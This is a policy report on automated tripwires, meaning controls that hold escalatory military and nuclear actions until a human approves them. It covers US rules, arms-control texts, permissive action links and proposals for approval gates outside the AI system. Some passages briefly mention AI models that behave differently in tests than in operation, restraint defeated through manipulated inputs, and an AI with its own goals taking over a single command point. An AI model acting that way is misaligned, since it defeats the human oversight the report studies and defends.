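# Automated tripwires that block escalatory military moves without human approval: design options and their limits

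## What an automated tripwire is and where it would sit in command and control

An automated tripwire is a control in a military command-and-control system that stops a certain kind of action until a human approves it. It has three parts: a trigger, which is the rule or detector that determines whether a proposed action needs approval; a block, which keeps the action from going ahead; and an approver, who is the person or people whose consent releases it. This report covers tripwires for escalatory moves, which intensify or widen a conflict in a way that at least one side considers significant. A first strike on another state's territory would usually count. Jamming an early-warning satellite or flying a drone across a border might also count, even though no shots are fired.

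In deterrence theory, the older use of the term, a tripwire force is a small body of troops that a state stations where an invader would have to attack them, as the United States did in West Berlin during the Cold War. The garrison could not have stopped a Soviet assault, but its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Unlike a tripwire force, which commits a state to escalate, an automated tripwire holds back the state's own forces.

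Parts of such a control, like the code locks on US nuclear weapons, have existed for decades. As far as public sources show, a general version that would monitor a whole command network for escalatory orders has only been proposed.

### The path of an order

Command and control, or C2, covers the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, describe it as how commanders plan, make and carry out decisions and monitor the results. A hypothetical order shows where an automated block could sit in this process. A frigate is patrolling off a disputed coast when its surveillance drone detects a shore radar that has just switched from searching to tracking.

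1. **Sensor report.** The drone sends its data to the ship. Software might react at once by steering the drone closer, over the border, or by turning on the ship's own fire-control radar. A block here would stop those reactions, which the other side could read as preparation for an attack.
2. **Analysis.** Software combines the drone's data with satellite images and intercepted signals, and labels the site a missile battery about to fire. A block would keep that label out of the targeting queue until an analyst confirms it.
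3. **Recommendation.** A decision-support system (software that analyses or recommends but does not execute) ranks the options: withdraw, jam the radar, destroy it. A block would withhold the strike option until a legal or policy officer has looked at it.
4. **Authorization.** The captain chooses the strike. A block would hold the order until someone with wider authority consents.
5. **Execution.** The fire-control system assigns a missile and launches it. A block in the launcher would demand a release code, and one in the missile could end the flight outside a permitted area.

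A tripwire placed early in the chain leaves more time, but there may be no definite action to judge yet, only a label on a map. At the launcher the action is definite, but by then several people and programs have already treated the radar as hostile, and an approver who comes in at that point inherits their framing. A single block at authorization also would not stop the drone's move across the border, because that move would never pass through authorization.

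### Five choices in every design

The trigger can be a list or a detector. A list names actions in advance, such as any strike inside a particular country. Operators can predict what it will catch, but it does not cover actions its drafters failed to foresee. A detector estimates whether a proposed action is escalatory, so it can catch actions nobody listed, but it can also block a harmless action (a false alarm) or let an escalatory one through (a miss).

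Designers then have to decide what the block stops. The narrow version stops only actions that software starts by itself. This is easier for commanders to accept, and on the frigate it would stop software from steering the drone over the border on its own. It would miss the strike, because the captain turned a machine's recommendation into a human order by choosing it. A wider version holds the action no matter who proposed it. An even wider version would pause everything the system is doing, including actions unrelated to the radar.

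The choice of approver is mostly a trade-off between context and availability. The operator at the console can answer within seconds but may know nothing about the negotiations under way in the capital, while a minister who knows about them may be asleep when approval is needed. Some designs would require approval from two people.

The information an approver sees probably matters as much as the approver's identity. A screen could show only a recommended strike and a confidence score, or it could add the underlying images, the alternatives and the reasons for doubt. Military Times reported that the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers at a congressional commission hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge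 the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this worse.

The last choice is what the system does by default if neither approval nor refusal arrives in time. It can hold the action and keep waiting, abort it, or proceed.

This default distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", two phrases used throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, the system waits for consent. US defences against small drones worked this way in 2021, when, according to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a Pentagon official told reporters that his forces had no authority to take the human out of the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it, as a warship's close-in gun does when it fires on incoming missiles in automatic mode. A system that gives its supervisor ten seconds to object and then proceeds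 is therefore an on-the-loop system, even if its screen has an "approve" button.

A fail-safe system withholds force when it fails or loses contact, while a fail-deadly system releases it. A munition is fail-safe if it breaks off its attack when it cannot finish within the area and time its commander set. The usual example of a fail-deadly system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which by most accounts could pass on launch orders after an attack had cut off the leadership, though accounts differ on how much it left to a human crew. A tripwire that blocks an action when no approval arrives is fail-safe in this sense, but whether blocking is safe depends on the action. An interceptor that waits for approval, for example, may let the missile through.

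DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the military should drop the loop vocabulary altogether, partly because whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. A well-specified tripwire deals with the first problem because its trigger identifies the action that needs consent, but it doesn't set a standard for the human's involvement either.

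### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main US rule on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a human to approve each action.

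The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, though a human can step in and stop the operator-supervised kind. The directive permits all of these but requires senior review for most autonomous weapons. Three top officials must approve the system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They approve the type of weapon, not individual strikes. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

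Officials themselves blur the point. A department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the directive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had corrected the same belief in an earlier analysis of the 2012 version, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Other governments use similarly loose wording. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states. None of these phrases by itself makes clear whether someone must consent to each action.

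The directive has two larger gaps as a check on escalation. First, it excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. On the frigate, that leaves out the surveillance drone and probably the software that labelled the radar and ranked the options. Second, it aims to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. A missile that destroys exactly the radar the captain chose is an intended engagement, even if the government on shore takes it for the opening of a war. Strategists use the term inadvertent escalation for a deliberate act that the person responsible did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. The directive also rules out extreme caution as a goal, specifying that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

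A revision of the directive appears to be overdue. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat environment and lessons from the war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Military Times was still citing the 2023 text as the rule after the mid-September hearing, and no new version had been reported by early December, though the department may have issued one without announcing it.

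Two other provisions of NSPM-11 bear on tripwires. The first rescinds the 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which appears to include a White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The second directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or prevent its use. A tripwire would probably violate this second provision if a vendor controlled it, but not necessarily if the military owned and operated it.

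### Where AI already works in command systems

Most of the AI now in US command systems sits in the analysis and recommendation steps. The main software is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program of record in March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls it effectively the backbone of the effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons in one network. The paper notes that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting. It does not yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time, and the services are building their own systems alongside it. Ukraine's Delta software has gone further in coordinating drones. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which Trabucco and Larsen discuss, analyse surveillance data to propose targets and identify suspected combatants.

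The Pentagon wants to use much more AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum that promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", and Military Times describes the accompanying strategy as a plan to redesign military workflows around current AI. The department has more than 300 AI projects in development. When the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, surveyed officials from ten of them, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a tripwire that checks actions while a system runs depends on that kind of monitoring.

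Targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. An unannounced revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the document, also includes the department's reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is consistent with the doctrine if it refers only to current systems. CSIS's paper argues that the gap between current and future systems is closing, and that Directive 3000.09 should therefore treat the software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

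The relevant decisions mostly come before a weapon is fired: which contact counts as hostile, which target goes to the top of the list, and which option a commander sees first. They also include cyber operations and the movement of unarmed drones, since these can alarm an adversary and the directive does not cover them.

Supporters of tripwires disagree about what form they should take. Some want law or policy to set a fixed list of actions that only a human may order. Others want a separate component, which the AI cannot override, to enforce the limits. A third group favours automatic pauses that slow a crisis down whatever its cause. Opponents argue that any hard-coded block will fail at the worst moment or give an advantage to an enemy who has none. Who is right depends largely on four factual questions: whether AI systems escalate in ways that need blocking, whether a machine can recognise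 an escalatory action, whether human approvers exercise judgment or merely sign off, and whether human approval is still workable when there are only minutes or seconds to decide.

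## The case for a fixed list of actions that only a human may order

The simplest trigger is a short list, set in law or an agreement between states, of actions that a machine may never order. Launching a nuclear weapon is the first item on nearly every list that governments or legislators have drafted, and often the only one.

The main attraction of a fixed list is that nobody has to judge during a crisis what counts as escalation. Whether a drone that strays across a border will alarm the other government depends on the border, the timing and other events, and both people and software can misjudge it. With a fixed list, the drafters decide once, in peacetime, to include acts that everyone agrees are escalatory, such as a nuclear launch, and the control then only has to recognise those acts.

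A fixed list also makes the rule testable. Engineers can send a launch system an order that no human has approved, one with a forged approval, and a garbled one, and check each time that nothing happens. To test a system that detects escalation, they would first need a large set of cases with agreed answers, and strategists would take years to agree on them. The launch test also stays the same when the military replaces the AI model that analyses its satellite images.

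A government can also tell a rival what is on the list. Its foreign ministry can publish a promise such as "No machine will order a nuclear launch" and repeat it in a crisis. Publishing a detector's settings would be unwise, because a rival who knew the threshold could stay just under it.

Most states would seem to give up little by making this promise. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* that states could agree on human control of nuclear weapons far more easily than on limits for other autonomous weapons, where automation can bring a decisive advantage on the battlefield. University of Pennsylvania researchers similarly suggest in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that AI in the nuclear domain may now offer more room for agreement than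 other nuclear or AI questions. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus.

One objection is that a promise that is easy to make may not prevent anything. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he could find no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he also expects this to become more likely without an agreement or norm against it, and a ban is easiest to pass before anyone has a program to defend. Some states may also give up more than others by making the promise. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former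 US arms-control officials, covers why the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to want a machine that can retaliate without them, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

### What the laws, bills and statements cover

Most of the texts so far are American. They differ mainly in how far back from the launch they reach.

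| Text | What it reserves for humans | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill against nuclear launch by autonomous AI, 2023 | No federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, with an autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control | Never enacted |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Agencies may not remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Apparently rescinded in June 2026 |
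| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, not binding |
| FY2025 defense act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | In force, as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee's FY2027 defense bill, June 2026 | No AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Not enacted |
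| Senator Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | No AI for the targeting of nuclear weapons | Not enacted |

The FY2025 act is the only one of these that is law, but Congress wrote the passage as a statement of policy, so it creates no offence and withholds no funding. Its wording is still the most useful of the six on one point, because it calls for a positive human action, which means the weapon is not launched if the person does nothing. "Human control", the phrase in the Biden–Xi statement, is looser, because a government could claim to have it while running a system that launches unless an officer objects.

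The Senate committee's text comes closest to a binding list. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text's nuclear clause as a categorical prohibition. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, had sought such a prohibition in 2023.

The word "decision" in the Senate clause is ambiguous. Read broadly, a ban on using AI for a decision to launch would cover software that helps a president decide. The committee probably meant only that AI may not make the decision itself, since it left out the ban on nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

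For autonomous weapons and military AI in general, the committee's text would require that operators can supervise a system, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The military would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. These rules would let a human stop a system, but only the nuclear clause would require human approval before a system acts, so the list of actions that only a human may order has one item. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigns testing under realistic conditions to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

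Congress had not passed the FY2027 act as of 3 December 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50–46. Staff nevertheless began merging the House bill with the Senate committee's text in September, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight published by Legal 500. The firm still thought enactment likely. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a package that might combine the act with government funding (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Defense Daily called support for the act tenuous in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The main disputes are over the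 war with Iran and the size of the budget, so the nuclear clause could pass or fail with the bill without much separate debate.

The fate of the White House framework is a good argument for putting such a rule in a statute, which a president can't repeal by memorandum. One administration issued the framework in October 2024, and the next appears to have cancelled it with a memorandum less than two years later.

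### What states have agreed

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear launches, but China was slow to join them. In July 2024, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* explained that an agreement would have required China to concede something in return for a promise the Americans had already made. Xi Jinping endorsed the principle of human control with Joe Biden in Lima four months later. This supports the view that a launch rule is easy to accept, though perhaps partly because it requires neither government to change what it is doing.

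In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It calls for human control over those systems. More than 110 states voted for it, but most nuclear-armed states did not, and such resolutions are not binding.

A separate UN process deals with autonomous weapons in general. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed at their review conference in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and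 Israel opposed that, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Even a binding instrument might not settle anything about nuclear command. The autonomous-weapons talks have shaped the whole debate on human control, but applying their principles to nuclear systems remains contentious, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025).

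### What a launch ban leaves out

Shanahan supports human control of launch and calls automating launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe". He worries that agreement on this point hides a harder problem, because a president's order comes at the end of a long process.

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces to carry them out. A ban on machine launch covers the last function and the final moment of decision-making. AI could do much of the work in the other three without violating the ban. The boundaries of the system are also unclear. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could do so.

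In a hypothetical case, an image-recognition model built for conventional targeting labels a column of trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. A language model summarises that report with a dozen others and leaves out the analyst's doubts. A planning tool then uses the summary to rank the options. The president reads a briefing that doesn't mention AI, chooses the first option and gives the order. Nobody has broken a rule against machine launch, because a human made the decision.

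Shanahan describes several ways that such errors could spread. Small mistakes in one model can grow as they pass through others, and automation bias makes people less likely to catch them. Adversaries can feed the system faked audio or video of political leaders. AI in neighbouring conventional systems can shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing that AI was involved. He thinks language models are a more immediate risk than their distance from the nuclear enterprise suggests, and he considered the models available in September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so brittleness is a weaker objection now, but leaders may still not know where an assessment came from.

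He also expects it to be much harder to enforce prohibitions on advanced AI agents, which act on their own across networks, than to direct them towards a task. Any such list consists entirely of prohibitions, so its supporters need a way to enforce it that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is entering nuclear work through analysis, where a launch ban has no effect. In March the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted him in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warned that speed could weaken human oversight of plans as well as of key decisions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military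 AI, were less alarmed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses less priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But intelligence analysis is one of the indirect routes that concern Shanahan, so their account doesn't contradict his.

### Whether a longer list would help

One response is to extend the rule from executing a nuclear decision to informing it, as the 2024 framework did using older wording. In a 2022 UN working paper, Britain, France and the United States promised, without mentioning AI, to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The State Department put the same language in the first draft of its political declaration on military AI, but, as Shanahan points out, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

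The wider wording covers the trucks in the example, at least in principle, but loses much of a list's appeal. Someone has to decide which actions are critical to informing a president. Early-warning systems have long relied on computers to process sensor data that no human could process by hand. An engineer can check whether a machine can launch a missile, but it's much less clear how to test whether a human remained properly involved in an assessment built from hundreds of sources.

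Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting is easier to apply, because choosing targets is a recognisable task that produces something people can inspect. Much of this work also happens in peacetime, when there is time for review. The drafters would still have to decide whether the ban covers a program that only locates a missile base, or one that checks a human planner's fallout calculations. The 2023 bill avoided some of these questions by covering only autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but that would exclude most planning software.

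Other authors want limits on the technology itself. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) calls for red lines on how much AI, and what type, states integrate into nuclear and related systems. SIPRI's later paper suggests that nuclear-armed states jointly identify the attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. Either approach could eventually produce items specific enough for a list, but neither has yet.

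A list seems to work for specific acts that a rule can name, such as launching a weapon, approving a target set or validating a launch message. It seems to work badly for influence on what a president believes about an adversary, because that happens gradually, through many people and programs. To address this influence, Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and that the military map where AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions. Disclosure doesn't block anything, but it would give the human at the end of the process a reason to ask questions. He leaves room for outright prohibitions if the mapping shows that the combined effects are bad enough.

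### Why rivals can't easily check the rule

Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with objects that states can count. Satellites can photograph silos and bombers, and under New START inspectors visited bases to check the number of warheads on a missile. A rule about who or what may order a launch covers software and procedures, which don't appear in satellite images.

Inspectors would need access to the programs that run a rival's nuclear command system. No government is likely to grant it, since the same access would expose weaknesses that the inspectors' country could exploit in a war. Even a full inspection would show only what was installed that day, and the operator could load a different version afterwards. Hardware that continuously reports which program is running might help in theory, but a nuclear state would have to accept a monitoring device inside its launch network. Inspectors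 who understood the code perfectly would still not know whether the officer who presses the approval button has any real freedom to refuse.

A rule can be useful even if no one can verify compliance, because governments have their own reasons to follow it. Secretly giving a machine launch authority mostly adds the risk of an accidental nuclear war, whereas hiding missiles gives a cheating state an advantage. These reasons are weakest for a government that expects an attack on its leadership. Such a government might change the software during a crisis, when its rival is least able to notice. Domestic law could supply some evidence of violations. If Congress required records and testing, a violation in the United States would leave evidence that legislators or the press might find. China would probably not produce equivalent evidence for outsiders.

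The Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, includes proposals that depend less on inspection. They come from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running US–China dialogue. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These additions lengthen the list but still cover only acts that a rule can name.

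The victim of a cyberattack may notice it, which is an improvement on a launch rule that outsiders cannot observe. But the victim might not be able to tell whether the other government ordered the attack or its software malfunctioned, and might have only minutes to decide. Jiang therefore wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side can explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. However, a government that had ordered the attack could use the hotline to give the same explanation.

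The existing US–China crisis line gives little reason for optimism. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says such silences occur because nobody in the Chinese hierarchy wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals.

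Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could otherwise use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy. The dialogue has done some groundwork for this. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American counterpart to a glossary by Chinese experts, and the two are meant to help each side understand the other's terms. Agreeing on one definition would be a further step.

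Scharre and Depp argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that the United States should seek agreements with other nuclear powers on the risks of AI in nuclear systems and on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles. They regard China's statement in Lima as a valuable first step on AI. A ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles would be somewhat easier to check than an agreement on AI, because states have to build, test and base the vehicles somewhere. Outsiders might still struggle to tell what a vehicle carries. The ban would also require a real concession from Russia, which has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

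## The case for enforcing approval outside the AI system

A law can reserve the authority to order a launch for humans, but an AI system with a working connection to a launcher can still fire it. Supporters of outside enforcement argue that a rule binds such a system only if a separate component withholds something the action requires, such as a code or an electrical connection, until a human approves. Engineers call this runtime enforcement because the component checks and blocks actions while the system is operating.

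The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Nuclear weapons already have some such safeguards.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal or political, from the ability to use them, which is physical. In most nuclear-armed countries, the people with the authority rank far above the people with the ability. The controls are there to stop the lower-ranking people from using the weapons without authorization.

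A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded device in or attached to a weapon. According to the U.S. Air Force, it prevents anyone from arming or firing the weapon until someone enters an authorized code. The code comes from higher command, so a crew can't arm the weapon on its own. Early PALs were little more than locks on the firing system. Newer ones encrypt the firing parameters, according to Surf Wiki's *Permissive action link*, and the warhead can't detonate properly until the right code decrypts them. Encryption is a much stronger control because a thief who cuts out the PAL, which might be enough to defeat a simple lock, still lacks information that the weapon needs.

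A Columbia University page on PALs lists the people they have to stop, including terrorists with a stolen bomb, insane American officers, and allies with their own plans for shared weapons. It quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Very little about how PALs work is public, so outsiders can't check whether the designers succeeded.

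The two-person rule divides the ability to use a weapon among several people. No one acting alone may carry out an operation with a US nuclear weapon. In a Minuteman missile's launch capsule, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

These controls must also let genuine orders through. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, since measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. Each nuclear state balances the two somewhat differently (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). Britain's missile submarines, by most accounts, have no PALs at all, because a crew that loses contact with London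 after an attack must still be able to fire.

The people who operate a lock may care more about always being able to launch than the people who ordered the lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that for years the Strategic Air Command set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this, but if Blair was right, the locks had almost no effect.

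The US military quantifies part of the "always" half. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a 2020 instruction for measuring the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon. Any approval step lowers a probability of this kind. To use invented numbers, suppose a conventional system carries out legitimate orders 98 percent of the time, and a new approver can be reached in time 95 percent of the time. The combined probability is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. A second approver, equally hard to reach and independent of the first, lowers it to about 88 percent. Commanders who object to a tripwire are often objecting to this loss of reliability.

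A PAL is a tripwire in the sense used here. Its trigger is any attempt to arm the weapon, its block is the missing code, and its default, if no one responds, is to hold indefinitely. It works well partly because it only has to check whether a code is correct. Control is much less secure after the code is released. War on the Rocks notes that US safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes use, and argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, when controlling escalation matters most. A tripwire for conventional forces would face the same problem if one approval unlocked a whole ship, so each approval should cover a single action and then expire.

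### Oktenli's three requirements

Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, applied similar reasoning to AI-enabled weapons in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism for it. When a military gives an autonomous system a tool that lets it act, nothing in the system's design guarantees that a human exercises judgment before the action is complete. He proposes building in three properties to address this gap.

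Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI system to decide whether the system may act. People who can shape a model's inputs can sometimes defeat restraint built into the model. He would keep that restraint as an early layer of protection but put the binding check at the point of action, anchored in hardware that the AI does not control.

Digital signatures are one way to enforce approval outside the AI system. The AI sends a proposed action to a gate, which is a separate computer between the AI and the weapon. If the action needs approval, the gate forwards the request to an approver, whose device signs a short message naming the action, the target and an expiry time. The weapon's controller ignores any command without a valid signature. The AI never has the signing key, so no argument it produces can substitute for a signature. A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved this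 particular action and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the target is what the approver thinks it is.

Oktenli next requires a time-limited pause before any high-stakes action. If authorization doesn't arrive before the pause ends, the system aborts. He argues that a supervisor who is "on the loop" often can't react before the machine has finished. In his view, any action a system completes before a human could intervene was in practice taken without authority, even though the commander still answers for the consequences. With abort as the default, a slow or distracted supervisor causes a missed action instead of an unapproved one.

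How much the system could do without approval would depend on what the action affects. It could collect more sensor data or reposition itself without asking, but a loitering munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need human approval. The system would also hand more decisions to humans when its inputs became less trustworthy or when its proposed action didn't match its own assessment of the situation. An operator would see four possible outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a human, holds, or aborts.

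Oktenli says he does not want to slow autonomy to human speed, which would give an adversary the advantage of tempo. A mandatory pause fits that aim only if few actions are serious enough to need one. In a fast battle with many strikes near civilians, repeated pauses could slow the system too much.

A big practical advantage of this design is that the gate works even if the AI is a black box. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that outsiders can't tell how a model will behave in a crisis by examining its code or weights. A model might also follow every visible procedure during a test and behave differently in operation. A gate at the launcher still blocks an unapproved launch, and nobody has to work out why the model proposed it.

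None of this is required yet. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop standard methods for assessing AI models and to set up senior governance for advanced systems. Oktenli treats these as supporting steps and wants program offices to require an enforcement layer as well.

### Which safeguards commanders accept

Oktenli mostly worries about a machine that acts without its commander's authority. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also considers a commander who gives a terrible order. Torges starts by observing that human officers are a safeguard against such orders. They normally obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful.

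Automation removes the people who could object to an order, one layer of command at a time. A pilot who directs several drones has no human wingmen who might hesitate. If an AI "mothership" then breaks down an order such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" into individual attacks, it replaces the officer who might have objected at that level. Eventually one person or system at the top could control a decisive share of the force. An outside hacker, an insider planning a coup, or an AI system with goals of its own would then have to compromise only that one point.

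Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. Integrity of command ensures the force acts only on genuine orders, mainly through cryptographic authentication and hardened communications. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised point can reach and avoids weaknesses common to every system. Soundness of command provides a check on the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

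He expects commanders to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and misbehaving machines. But soundness constrains the commander, and the commander usually has to agree to it first.

US nuclear command has elaborate protection against a launch by anyone who lacks the president's authority, but very little against a bad decision by the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) describes a system that is designed to remove obstacles to a presidential launch and has no deliberative process. The two-person rule doesn't fill this gap, because the crews who follow it are checking that the order is genuine rather than judging the decision.

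Some people resist soundness checks for reasons other than self-interest. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* credits the launch protocol with taking the decision away from the military and giving it to an elected civilian. Giving a general a veto could weaken that civilian control. The other usual argument is that an attack might leave only minutes to respond. The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that situations requiring an immediate launch decision are the exception, so they don't justify sole authority in all the others.

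The distinction between integrity and soundness safeguards helps predict which tripwires a military would adopt. A narrow tripwire that stops only actions initiated by software is an integrity safeguard, and it gives a commander more control. A wider one that also holds the commander's own orders until someone else consents is a soundness safeguard. It would catch more escalatory moves, but a legislature or head of government would probably have to impose it.

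### Older engineering designs

Engineers have put separate checks around complicated controllers for about three decades. The three designs closest to Oktenli's proposal offer guarantees that depend on different assumptions.

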